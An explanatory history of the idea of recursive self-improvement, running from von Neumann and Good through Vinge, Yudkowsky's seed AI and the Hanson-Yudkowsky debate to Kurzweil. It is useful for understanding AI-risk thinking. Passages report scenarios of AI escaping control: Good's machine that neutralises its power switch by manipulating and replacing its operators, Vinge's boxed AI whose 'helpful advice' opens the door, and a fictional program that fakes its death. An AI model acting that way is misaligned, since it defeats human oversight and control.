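# How the idea of self-improving AI moved from niche theory into mainstream discourse

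## The idea and its first statements, 1948 to 1993

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself or its successors, and each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Mathematicians reached parts of the idea within a few years of the first electronic computers. The British statistician I. J. Good then argued that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, so it would design a better machine, which would design a better one again. Most people still meet the idea in this form. For some thirty years the argument had few readers outside mathematics, computing and science fiction. Mailing lists, conferences and popular books later brought the idea to newspapers and governments, and by 2026 AI companies were announcing plans to pursue a version of it.

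### Four terms and four questions

Recursive self-improvement is a mechanism. An *intelligence explosion*, Good's phrase, is a result it might have, a rapid rise in machine intelligence that leaves human ability far behind. Either could happen without the other. AI systems might improve their successors for decades in steps so small that nobody would call it an explosion, and machine intelligence might jump for an unrelated reason, such as a sudden fall in the price of computing.

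The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used *singularity* for the claim that once beings more intelligent than humans exist, people can no longer foresee what happens next. *Superintelligence* refers to a level of ability, regardless of how or how quickly a system reaches it. Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that title, describes it as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas.

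Writers often use these terms interchangeably. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, notes that people now often call the intelligence explosion "the singularity", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has used Vinge's word more broadly still. As a result, evidence for one claim gets treated as evidence for another. Showing that AI systems write much of the code for the next AI systems, for example, reveals something about the mechanism, but it doesn't establish whether an explosion will follow or whether anyone can see past it.

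Four questions help to distinguish versions of the idea, which can differ on all four even when writers use the same vocabulary. The first is what improves, which could be a program's own code, the design of its successor, the hardware, or perhaps the human brain. The second is who directs the work, which might be engineers with machine help, machines alone, or nobody, as in biological evolution. The third is how fast the improvement goes. Bostrom later divided takeoff, his term for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, into fast and slow. The fourth is what happens to people, who may end up rich, idle, governed or dead.

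### Von Neumann's automata and Turing's forecast

John von Neumann, the mathematician whose work shaped the design of early computers, came to the subject through a puzzle about biology. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, it seems that a machine must contain a full description of any machine it builds, plus the means to carry out that description, so complexity should fall with each generation. Yet living things reproduce without this loss, and they have become more complex as they evolved.

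He answered the puzzle with a construction, which he presented at a symposium in September 1948 and published in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Automaton A floats in a reservoir of spare parts and builds whatever machine an instruction describes. Automaton B copies instructions. A controller, C, makes A build the machine and B copy the instruction, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. When the assembly A + B + C is given an instruction that describes A + B + C, it builds a working duplicate of itself, with the instruction for the next duplicate already inside. This isn't circular, because the assembly exists before anyone writes its description.

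If the instruction also describes another machine, F, the automaton builds F along with a copy of itself. A random change to the description of F alters F but leaves the automaton able to reproduce, much like a non-lethal mutation. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. He put this more strongly in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which were published in 1966, after his death, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Above a "critical size", he said, the building of automata by automata "can become explosive". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of elementary parts, at a time when the largest computer, ENIAC, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes.

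The timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) places the 1949 passage very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but the process von Neumann described lacks intelligence. His builder follows an instruction that someone has to supply, and he expected a more complex product to need a longer instruction. Better designs arise only by accident, so nobody directs the work. He said nothing about speed beyond the word "explosive", and he conceded that he could not yet define or measure the "complication" that was supposed to increase.

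Alan Turing, an English mathematician and wartime codebreaker, started from thinking instead of construction. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he compared minds with atomic piles. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical," meaning that an idea put into one produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and turn a single idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

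The arithmetic behind this comparison recurs in every later version of the argument. Suppose each idea produces *k* further ideas on average. The chain dies out if *k* is below one and grows if *k* is above one, so a small difference in *k* can change the outcome. If *k* is 0.8, one idea leads to about five in all, counting itself. If *k* is 1.2, the twentieth step alone yields about 38.

In 1951 Turing wrote in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In his talk *Can digital computers think?*, which the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May that year, he gave a milder warning that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly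 humbled". In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), the computer scientist Yorick Wilks traces the idea of an artificial superintelligence to this warning and to Good. Turing predicted that machines would surpass people, but he did not argue that they would design their successors. He expected them to learn from experience and to sharpen their wits on one another.

### Good's argument

Good joined the two halves of the idea. According to the filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, Good had been Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, where the two played chess and talked about intelligent machines. On 17 December 1958 Good lectured at an IBM laboratory on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. IBM printed the lecture as *Speculations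 on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Nearly all of it is about neurons, random wiring and Rosenblatt's theorems, which he seemed to have withdrawn.

On the last page of the text, Good predicted an "explosion". Once someone had a machine that was good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could design a better one, and the explosion would "clearly" occur. Machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good wrote that whether this led to a utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

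Good also had a view about speed. He thought that no mechanical brain would be much use until it came near a critical size, and that the world would therefore pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. From this he drew a practical conclusion: work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. His guess for a really useful artificial brain was twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. (Barrat dates the perceptron assignment to 1960 and the birth of the idea to talks two years after that. The printed lecture is earlier than both.)

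The famous version appeared in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A dating note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, traces the work to talks in October 1962 and January 1963. Good held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when it came out, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Much of the monograph is a theory of how assemblies of neurons produce thought. The argument about the explosion takes up a few sentences, and it runs like this:

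1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, if it proves "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

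All of this assumes that somebody can build the first machine. Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that building a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless, since there is an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. In the passage that Barrat quotes, Good calls this only "fairly probable".

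If we grant him the first machine, the first round of self-improvement more or less follows. If people built the machine at the limit of their skill, and it designs better than they do, it can produce something better than itself. Even this step has a complication, because the definition compares the machine with any one person, while computers are the work of teams and whole industries. A machine might outdo every single engineer and still fall short of the profession as a whole.

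Step 4 needs an assumption beyond the definition and the premise about design. The second machine is a better designer than the first, but its job is harder, because it has to improve on a better design, and the easy improvements have already been made. Good assumes that the machine's extra ability at least makes up for the extra difficulty, and that the same is true of every later machine.

A small example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose the first redesign adds ten units of ability. If every later redesign adds half as much as the one before it, the total gain can never exceed twenty units, however many redesigns follow. If every redesign adds a tenth more than the one before, the total grows without limit. If each redesign also takes half as long as the last, the whole infinite series fits into twice the time the first one took. Good wrote that better machines would "unquestionably"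 lead to an explosion, but his premises are compatible with all three cases, including the first, where the total gain is limited.

Barrat is too generous in calling Good's paragraph a simple and elegant proof. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called a modest first program built to rewrite itself a "seed AI", later recast the paragraph as a question about growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked what return a mind gets when it reinvests its cognitive gains in further cognition, and he treated the answer as an open problem.

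Good was clearer on the other questions. In his account, the design of machines improves, and machines direct the work once the first ultraintelligent machine exists. He declined to guess what principles they would use. On the consequences, he opened the monograph with a sentence that sounds strange beside the later literature: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat reasonably infers a connection with the Cold War and with Good's experience of machines that had helped to defeat Germany.

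Barrat complains that writers almost always drop this opening, along with the condition about docility. The organism.earth collection keeps the opening but puts a full stop before the condition. With the condition included, Good's view is much less comfortable, because people need the machine to survive and may also need it to explain how to control it.

Good later doubted his opening sentence. In 1998 the computing society of the IEEE, an engineers' organisation, gave him an award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but his former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death. In it Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are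 lemmings".

This evidence comes from one private document, reported by one writer, Barrat, who had a book to sell on the same theme. He presents it as a complete reversal of Good's view, but the change was probably smaller. Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in the 1959 text. In 1970 he explained that a power switch might not help, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed. The 1998 note keeps the idea of the explosion but changes his estimate of the odds that people would survive it.

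### What Vinge changed

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In March 1993 he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in Ohio. In the abstract, he predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." The paper quotes Good's paragraph, including the condition that the machine be docile, and then makes claims that go well beyond Good's.

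Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, so his argument no longer depended on a computer program that designs computers. Computers might become intelligent themselves, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might bind people and computers so closely that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. He thought the routes that build on human minds were very likely easier than AI alone, and that the Internet might be the first to become superhumanly intelligent. He kept the feedback loop but made it more general. When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress speeds up, and part of that progress is the creation of even greater intelligence in even less time.

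Vinge also gave specific dates, saying that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He did so because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge based the range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which was evidence of how much computing power would be available but not of whether anyone would know what to do with it.

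The word "singularity" came from von Neumann through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology. It seemed to be approaching some essential singularity beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge observed that von Neumann appeared to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the idea because it is what prevents prediction. He also distinguished a mind that is merely fast from one of a different kind. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight, and by this analogy people are in the dog's position when they try to imagine a strongly superhuman mind.

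Vinge departed most sharply from Good on the question of control. He wrote that Good had grasped the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. A machine of the kind Good described, he argued, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and using their results safely. In response, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. He thought built-in rules would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Legal bans, he argued, would only ensure that somebody else built the machines first. He counted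 human extinction among the possible outcomes and was not certain that it was the worst.

The prisoner analogy assumes a machine that wants to get out, and Vinge does not explain why it would. The argument from competition is stronger because it requires assumptions only about what governments and companies do, not about what machines want. It is also the reason Good gave in his 1998 note.

Vinge was more open than Good about how runaway self-improvement might fail to start. He described a future in which hardware stops improving early in the 2000s because nobody manages to automate the complex design work, leaving engineers with very powerful machines that they cannot improve further. Good had assumed that machines would take over this design work, and Vinge made that step something observers could watch for.

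Vinge also expected ideas to spread ever faster as the singularity approached, so that even the most radical would soon become commonplace. When he began writing, a new idea seemed to take decades to seep into the culture. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. His own subject had spread much more slowly than that. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion had been in print for 34 years when Vinge spoke, and Vinge had raised the matter himself in the magazine *Omni* ten years earlier, but it was still nowhere near commonplace.

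### Why so few people took it up

The idea stayed niche partly because of where its first statements appeared. Von Neumann's remark about explosive synthesis was not published until seventeen years after he made it, and Turing's *Heretical Theory* was published only after his death. Good put his first version at the end of a technical lecture on neural networks, and his second in a volume for computer specialists. Of these statements, only Turing's radio talk reached a general audience, and it left out the mechanism.

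Computers were still too limited to give people much reason to examine the idea closely. An argument about what happens after human-level AI was of little practical use to researchers who could not see how to reach it. Von Neumann estimated in 1949 that the human nervous system was roughly a million times more complicated than the large computers of the time. Vinge reports that at an August 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants still thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, and a minority thought the gap might be vastly larger. He expected critics of machine intelligence to get favorable press until the hardware caught up.

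Vinge explains that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, ran into the problem in their ordinary work. The further they extrapolated, the more they felt "an opaque wall across the future". In Dennis Feltham Jones's *Colossus* (1966), a superpower's computer improves itself until it controls the planet. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program spreads through computer networks, finds ways to raise its own intelligence and fakes its death to grow in secret. According to History of Information, Stanley Kubrick consulted Good for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Fiction kept the idea in circulation, but it may also have made the idea easier to dismiss. Good seems to have been aware of this difficulty by 1965, when he insisted that his remarks were "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction".

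A few people elsewhere did notice the idea. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1966 that programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement would set off a rapid evolutionary process. *Human Enhancement Beyond the Machine Age*, a text for designers, quotes the sentence and tells its readers to feel some urgency. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence and that humanity must build them anyway to survive other dangers. But these were scattered remarks by people who mainly worked on other things. In a 1970 paper, Good had called for an association to study ultraintelligent machines and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. Apparently no article cited the paper on this subject until 2012.

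Early critics of the idea are also hard to find. When a reader of the 2012 timeline objected that it left out the sceptics, its compiler asked for examples of criticism of the intelligence explosion from before 1993, and nobody in the discussion gave any. Vinge cites the philosopher John Searle and the physicist and philosopher Roger Penrose as opponents, but they had argued against the possibility of thinking machines in general.

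Vinge's paper was more likely than its predecessors to reach a wide audience. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly altered version in winter 1993, and Vinge put a notice on the electronic text allowing anyone to copy, translate and distribute all of it in any medium.

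## Mailing lists, the Singularity Institute and the self-rewriting program, 1996 to 2008

The most persistent readers of Vinge's paper were on an email list started in 1991 by the Extropians, a loose group of enthusiasts who expected technology to end ageing, scarcity and most other human limits. Members argued about freezing the dead, molecular machines, markets and AI. Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson were members. In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* on the list. In the announcement, *Sites* (1996), he offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

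In one passage of the essay, Yudkowsky supposed that computers double in speed every eighteen months and that programs running on them take over the engineering. Each doubling would then take half as long as the one before, and the whole series would end in three years. By September 1998 he no longer defended this as a forecast. In his post *The Moore's Law Argument*, he called it an illustration of positive feedback. He wrote that nothing justified assuming the doublings would go on forever, and that the series made minds faster but not more intelligent.

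He was already thinking about publicity. He suggested that members draft a form letter to introduce outsiders to the singularity, separately from the rest of Extropian culture. He expected the idea to spread faster than that culture because it was "smaller, slimmer, less vulnerable, easier to remember", as another member, Hal Finney (1996), quoted him in a reply. That same week, in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996), he wrote uninvited to someone *Fortune* had interviewed and complained that nobody else on the list had bothered. Few people outside the group were listening. When a member claimed in 1998 that the group had a huge edge over the rest of humanity, someone replied in the thread *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, "We ain't got no money. We ain't got no power."

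A narrower list, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), opened in February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list where advanced subjects took priority over going over the basics again. This suited people who wanted to work out details but gave anyone who doubted the basics little reason to stay.

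### The seed AI

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's paper. Thirteen did, including Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement. More was sure that somebody would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to something drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection anyone had raised, and realised that his answer needed its own page.

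Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE*, announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* on 7 September, when it was half finished and already "a fairly massive tome". One of its alternative titles, "The Art of Seed AIs", is the earliest traceable use of "seed AI". In November 1999 he told the mailing list that he had invented the term, and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. He acknowledged that researchers in artificial life might have coined the phrase independently. Messages from the list's first years are still private and may include an earlier use.

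He set out the mechanism the same evening in *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), using three quantities. Power is the computing hardware available to the program, efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power, and intelligence depends on both.

In a scenario where computing power stays fixed, programmers write the first version of a program that can do some programming and can read its own code. It finds a wasteful routine, rewrites it, and gets more intelligence out of the same machine. It is now a better programmer, so when it goes over its code again, it may find improvements it missed the first time. The resulting version then starts the next round.

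The loop can stall at any round. In a later message on "AI big wins", Yudkowsky pictured the program working through a list of possible improvements, starting with the most valuable, so that returns fall as it moves down the list. The process continues only if finishing the list makes the program intelligent enough to write a new one. Otherwise the AI has "bottlenecked". He expected the worst bottleneck where the program had to understand its own architecture, and he thought that an AI that got past this point would "go all the way". In Turing's atomic pile analogy, *k* would then be above one. Yudkowsky believed that feedback made values of *k* close to one unlikely, so he predicted long stalls and sudden leaps, with little in between.

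Yudkowsky's own numbers allowed for different outcomes. A clumsy first AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain to be barely conscious. If it later became as efficient as the process that wires up a brain, its old abilities would fit into 1 per cent of its hardware, leaving the other 99 per cent free for new ones. A less efficient first program would therefore lead to a bigger eventual jump. But if human programmers wrote efficient code from the start, the AI might reach human level on a tenth of a brain's power, with nothing in reserve, and stay there for years, though he guessed ten at most. Later summaries tend to omit this second case. They also tend to omit the programmers, whom he expected to spend a long period adding computers and adjusting the code. LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry, for example, on a site that grew out of his blogging, defines such a program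 as one that rewrites itself "without human intervention".

When Hanson asked what all this was based on, Yudkowsky replied on 8 September, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". Nobody had built it, though, and existing programs gave reason to doubt that it would work that way. Finney (1999), in *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, told the list about a 1984 doctoral project on a program that operated on itself in small steps. Perry had hoped its intelligence would grow exponentially. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, revised its own rules of thumb and got some striking results, but then stopped improving.

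Yudkowsky's explanation was the same for both. A limited set of rules, applied to a limited set of problems, can produce only a limited set of improvements. After that, the new rules may work faster but can't improve in new ways. This explanation is sensible, but it gives no reason why a seed AI would avoid the same limit. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives a simple example of the same pattern. A program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own code, might gain 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and soon nothing.

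### Learning, science and proof

Many programs already changed themselves in 1998. A chess program can adjust how it values a position after every game. But the adjustment procedure stays as the programmers wrote it, so the program gets better at chess but not at learning. In a 2002 post on *Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky called learning "weakly self-improving" and reserved "strongly self-improving" for systems that also alter the machinery that does the learning, ultimately down to the source code.

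Yudkowsky drew a similar line between a seed AI and human science. Scientists pass on better theories and instruments to each generation, but the human brain has hardly changed in thousands of years. He used letters to describe the difference. Evolution, B, improves humans, A. If humans learn to edit their own genes, A improves B, which improves A, but each cycle has to wait for children to grow up. In a seed AI, C improves C. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, objected that cultures choose what to teach the young and so change themselves, which makes them "as 'self-enhancing' as you like". His objection has some merit, because writing and algebra changed what people could think about without changing the brain's biological design. The contrast with science therefore matters only to the extent that the unchanging brain limits discovery, and neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had a way to measure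 that.

The same thread also included the question of what "better" means when a machine designs a better machine, since "better at designing the next one" is circular. The reply quoted *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which conceded that some of its designs would have to be measured against a separate problem.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a strict answer, which he called the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine starts with a goal in mathematical form and a set of axioms that describe its own hardware and code. One part searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches, but only after it has proved that making the change now serves the goal better than continuing to search with the code unchanged. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) call this the strictest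 mathematical form of recursive self-improvement.

The Gödel machine is also nearly useless in practice. Yampolskiy groups it with methods that are optimal in theory but need an impossibly long search, and Zhang and colleagues report that builders of self-modifying systems now test changes on benchmarks instead of proving them. The design does separate the soundness of self-improvement from its speed, which people on the mailing lists usually conflated. A Gödel machine never makes a change that its axioms count as a mistake, but it might search for a century and find no proof that would let it improve.

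### From building the AI to warning about it

Yudkowsky meant to build a seed AI himself. On 1 January 2000 he published *The Plan to Singularity*, which estimated costs and proposed using open-source AI development to start an industry. He announced it with a target date of 2010, provided that work began soon. On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins. A note on the plan then marked some of its strategy as obsolete, because a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought.

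The earliest traceable use of "recursive self-improvement" comes from a notice about the institute's tax status. Yudkowsky told the Extropians in April 2001 that the institute had become a tax-exempt charity, and the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, carried a longer version on its news site. This notice defined seed AI as "AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky had used "self-enhancement" in 1998 and "self-improving" AI in a May 2000 announcement. The definition also appears in his *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which reached print only in 2007. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes it under that later date, so a reader could easily date the phrase six years too late.

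According to the same notice, the institute's long-term purpose was to build the seed AI that would become the first AI more intelligent than people. The institute was also starting to "evangelize Friendly AI", its name for AI with benevolent goals, to other projects. Less than two years earlier, Yudkowsky had seen little need for this. In an August 1999 post, he argued that a "bad" AI that posed a serious threat should be fairly hard to design, since a program with distorted motives shouldn't be able to reach superintelligence. But in *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published in 2001, he treated the creation of a superintelligence and its benefit to the world as separate questions.

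The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now says that it began in order to accelerate progress towards AI more intelligent than humans, and turned to aligning such AI with human values between 2000 and 2003. Documents from the time support this and suggest that the turn was gradual. In July 2001, after *Creating Friendly AI*, the institute launched a project to create a new programming language, Flare. For some years it wanted both to build the AI and to make it safe. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its mission only later became reducing the risk from unfriendly AI.

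Yudkowsky's conclusion changed over these years, though the mechanism he described did not. In 1996 he saw a runaway process as a reason to hurry. Once he stopped assuming that intelligence brings good motives, he concluded that the goals of the first such program might determine everything that followed, because people would have little time to correct them. In 2004 the Singularity Institute took a simple version of this argument to the public. It used its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), to ask for designers and writers for a website, "3 Laws Unsafe", in time for the July release of the film *I, Robot*. The site attacked the novelist Isaac Asimov's rules for robots, which were far better known than seed AI.

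### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist. He and Yudkowsky had laid out most of their disagreement ten years before the debate that made it known. In September 1998, Hanson answered the seed AI posts by appealing to the long history of people becoming more capable. He wrote that a cleverer creature makes better use of any given improvement but has already used up the easy ones. He also argued that growth is social, since a whole economy improves together, and that big easy gains are rare, so most growth comes from accumulating small ones.

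Yudkowsky accepted this for the last 50,000 years of human genetic evolution. Over longer spans he saw stability broken by sudden leaps, such as the arrival of the Cro-Magnons, and he saw the history of AI as a few big wins among many failures. Hanson replied that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress in AI, someone could write them on one page, and anybody who understood the page would program AI about as well as an expert. Plainly, nobody could learn to do so from one page. He added that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from EURISKO, concluding that researchers had already found most of the big wins and that progress now depended on collecting a great many small pieces of knowledge. Hanson thought the leaps in human history were jumps in the rate of growth, since the number of Cro-Magnons didn't rise a hundredfold in a few years.

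Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their debate in November 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. MIRI later collected the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools. It would work in secret until it could suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. He said that no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in all of history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

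Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would rapidly improve one another, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood where computing was going better than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights besides the few key ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool was implausible, a small team of AI minds was any different.

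Hanson then listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Information leaks and shared standards narrow the gap, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He said this explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. The mouse made Engelbart's engineers a little quicker but did not change their brains. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would gain more from past successes than human teams do.

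The comparison with brains was Yudkowsky's main evidence that a leap was possible. Human and chimpanzee brains consist of much the same parts, and the two lines separated only a few million years ago, yet humans dominate the planet and chimpanzees survive only where people let them. A fairly small change in design can thus bring an enormous gain in power, and chimpanzees got no share of that gain. The weakness of the comparison is that humans owe much of their lead to culture, which is social and cumulative in the way Hanson described. The example also comes from evolution, and Yudkowsky had insisted in 1998 that nobody could draw conclusions about a seed AI from evolved brains. Hanson pointed out at the time that Yudkowsky was drawing such conclusions himself.

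Both men qualified their positions. Yudkowsky had said in 1998 that he was not certain, and that the first big breakthrough might take a long time. Hanson granted that growth could speed up sharply again, that small teams had sometimes gained disproportionate power, and that one early form of life seemed to have wiped out every trace of its rivals. He thought later transitions had been less lopsided, mainly because information leaked more easily.

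Two measurements could have helped decide between Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. The first was to hold an AI project's hardware and staff fixed while the system did part of the work on its successor. Yudkowsky's loop would be running if each round brought a larger gain than the one before, or the same gain sooner, but not if the gains shrank, as they do for the program that speeds up its own code. The second was the gap between the leading project and its nearest rival, which would have tested Hanson's prediction that leaks would keep any lead short. Nobody could make the first measurement in 2008, because no program could do useful research on AI. Five years later, Yudkowsky wrote that very little had yet been done to treat Good's thesis formally.

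The debate also combined two separate questions: how fast AI improves and how much of the gain one project keeps. If a whole industry improved very fast while its members kept copying one another, Yudkowsky would be right about the speed and Hanson about the sharing.

### Into academic print

A few months before the debate, Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky's chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, discussed recursive self-improvement in a book that also covered asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Citing Good, he called recursive self-improvement the obvious reason to suspect that an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast. He reused Turing's comparison with an atomic pile to show how small the difference could be between a process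 that dies out and one that keeps growing. In the first, each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements, and in the second, to 1.0006.

The idea of superintelligence had already appeared in academic print. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, published in a futures journal, Bostrom (1998) had argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, relying heavily on estimates of the brain's processing power. *Levels of Organization* had appeared in a 2007 collection for AI researchers, but it was mostly about how to build a mind. The Oxford chapter was shorter and didn't require readers to be interested in programming, and scholars of other dangers could cite it instead of a mailing list.

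Yudkowsky had no degree and no university post, so the volume's other contributors lent him some credibility. They included the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote the foreword. A few years earlier, as *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* recounts, Rees had placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

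## Conferences, investors and academic philosophers, 2006 to 2013

By the time Yudkowsky's chapter appeared, Kurzweil, who had built the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind, had taken the word "singularity" to far more readers than the mailing lists ever reached. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, was a best seller, but its central argument differed from Good's.

### Kurzweil's curves

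Around 1980, to decide when to release his inventions, Kurzweil plotted how much computing power $1,000 would buy each year. As Lev Grossman recounts in *Time* (2011), the amount doubled every couple of years, and the curve stayed smooth when Kurzweil extended it back to 1900, through the eras of vacuum tubes and relays. He found similar curves for memory prices, DNA sequencing and the number of Internet hosts, and called the pattern the law of accelerating returns.

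In an appendix to the book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he derived the curve from two assumptions. The speed of computation, *V*, is proportional to the world's knowledge, *W*, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the speed of computation:

*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*, so d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*

The solution to these equations is exponential growth, in which knowledge increases by the same percentage every year, though Kurzweil thought his data showed the percentage itself rising. The feedback in the equations passes through engineers, factories and markets. Nothing in them marks the point at which a machine becomes a better designer than a person.

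The crucial moment in I. J. Good's argument is when machines start to improve their own design. A program that can do this might stall for years or leap ahead in a week, and we can't predict which from the price of computing. Past price trends come from years when people designed the chips, so they are no longer a guide once machines do.

Kurzweil set the singularity's date, 2045, in the hardware chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*; "runaway AI" gets one subsection elsewhere in the book. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he projected that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second by the early 2030s. He combined this with world spending on computing and chose a year in which the total seemed large enough to disrupt human society. The date therefore depends on a hardware trend and a guess about how much computing would cause that disruption. He expected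 human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, some fifteen years before the singularity, a delay that anyone relying on Good's loop would have to explain.

In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that machine intelligence would have access to its own design and improve itself in an "increasingly rapid redesign cycle", until unenhanced people could no longer follow. But the book's definition of the singularity, quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), mentions only a period of technological change so rapid and deep that human life is "irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil also borrowed Vinge's image of a horizon that people cannot see past, though he described at length what he expected beyond it.

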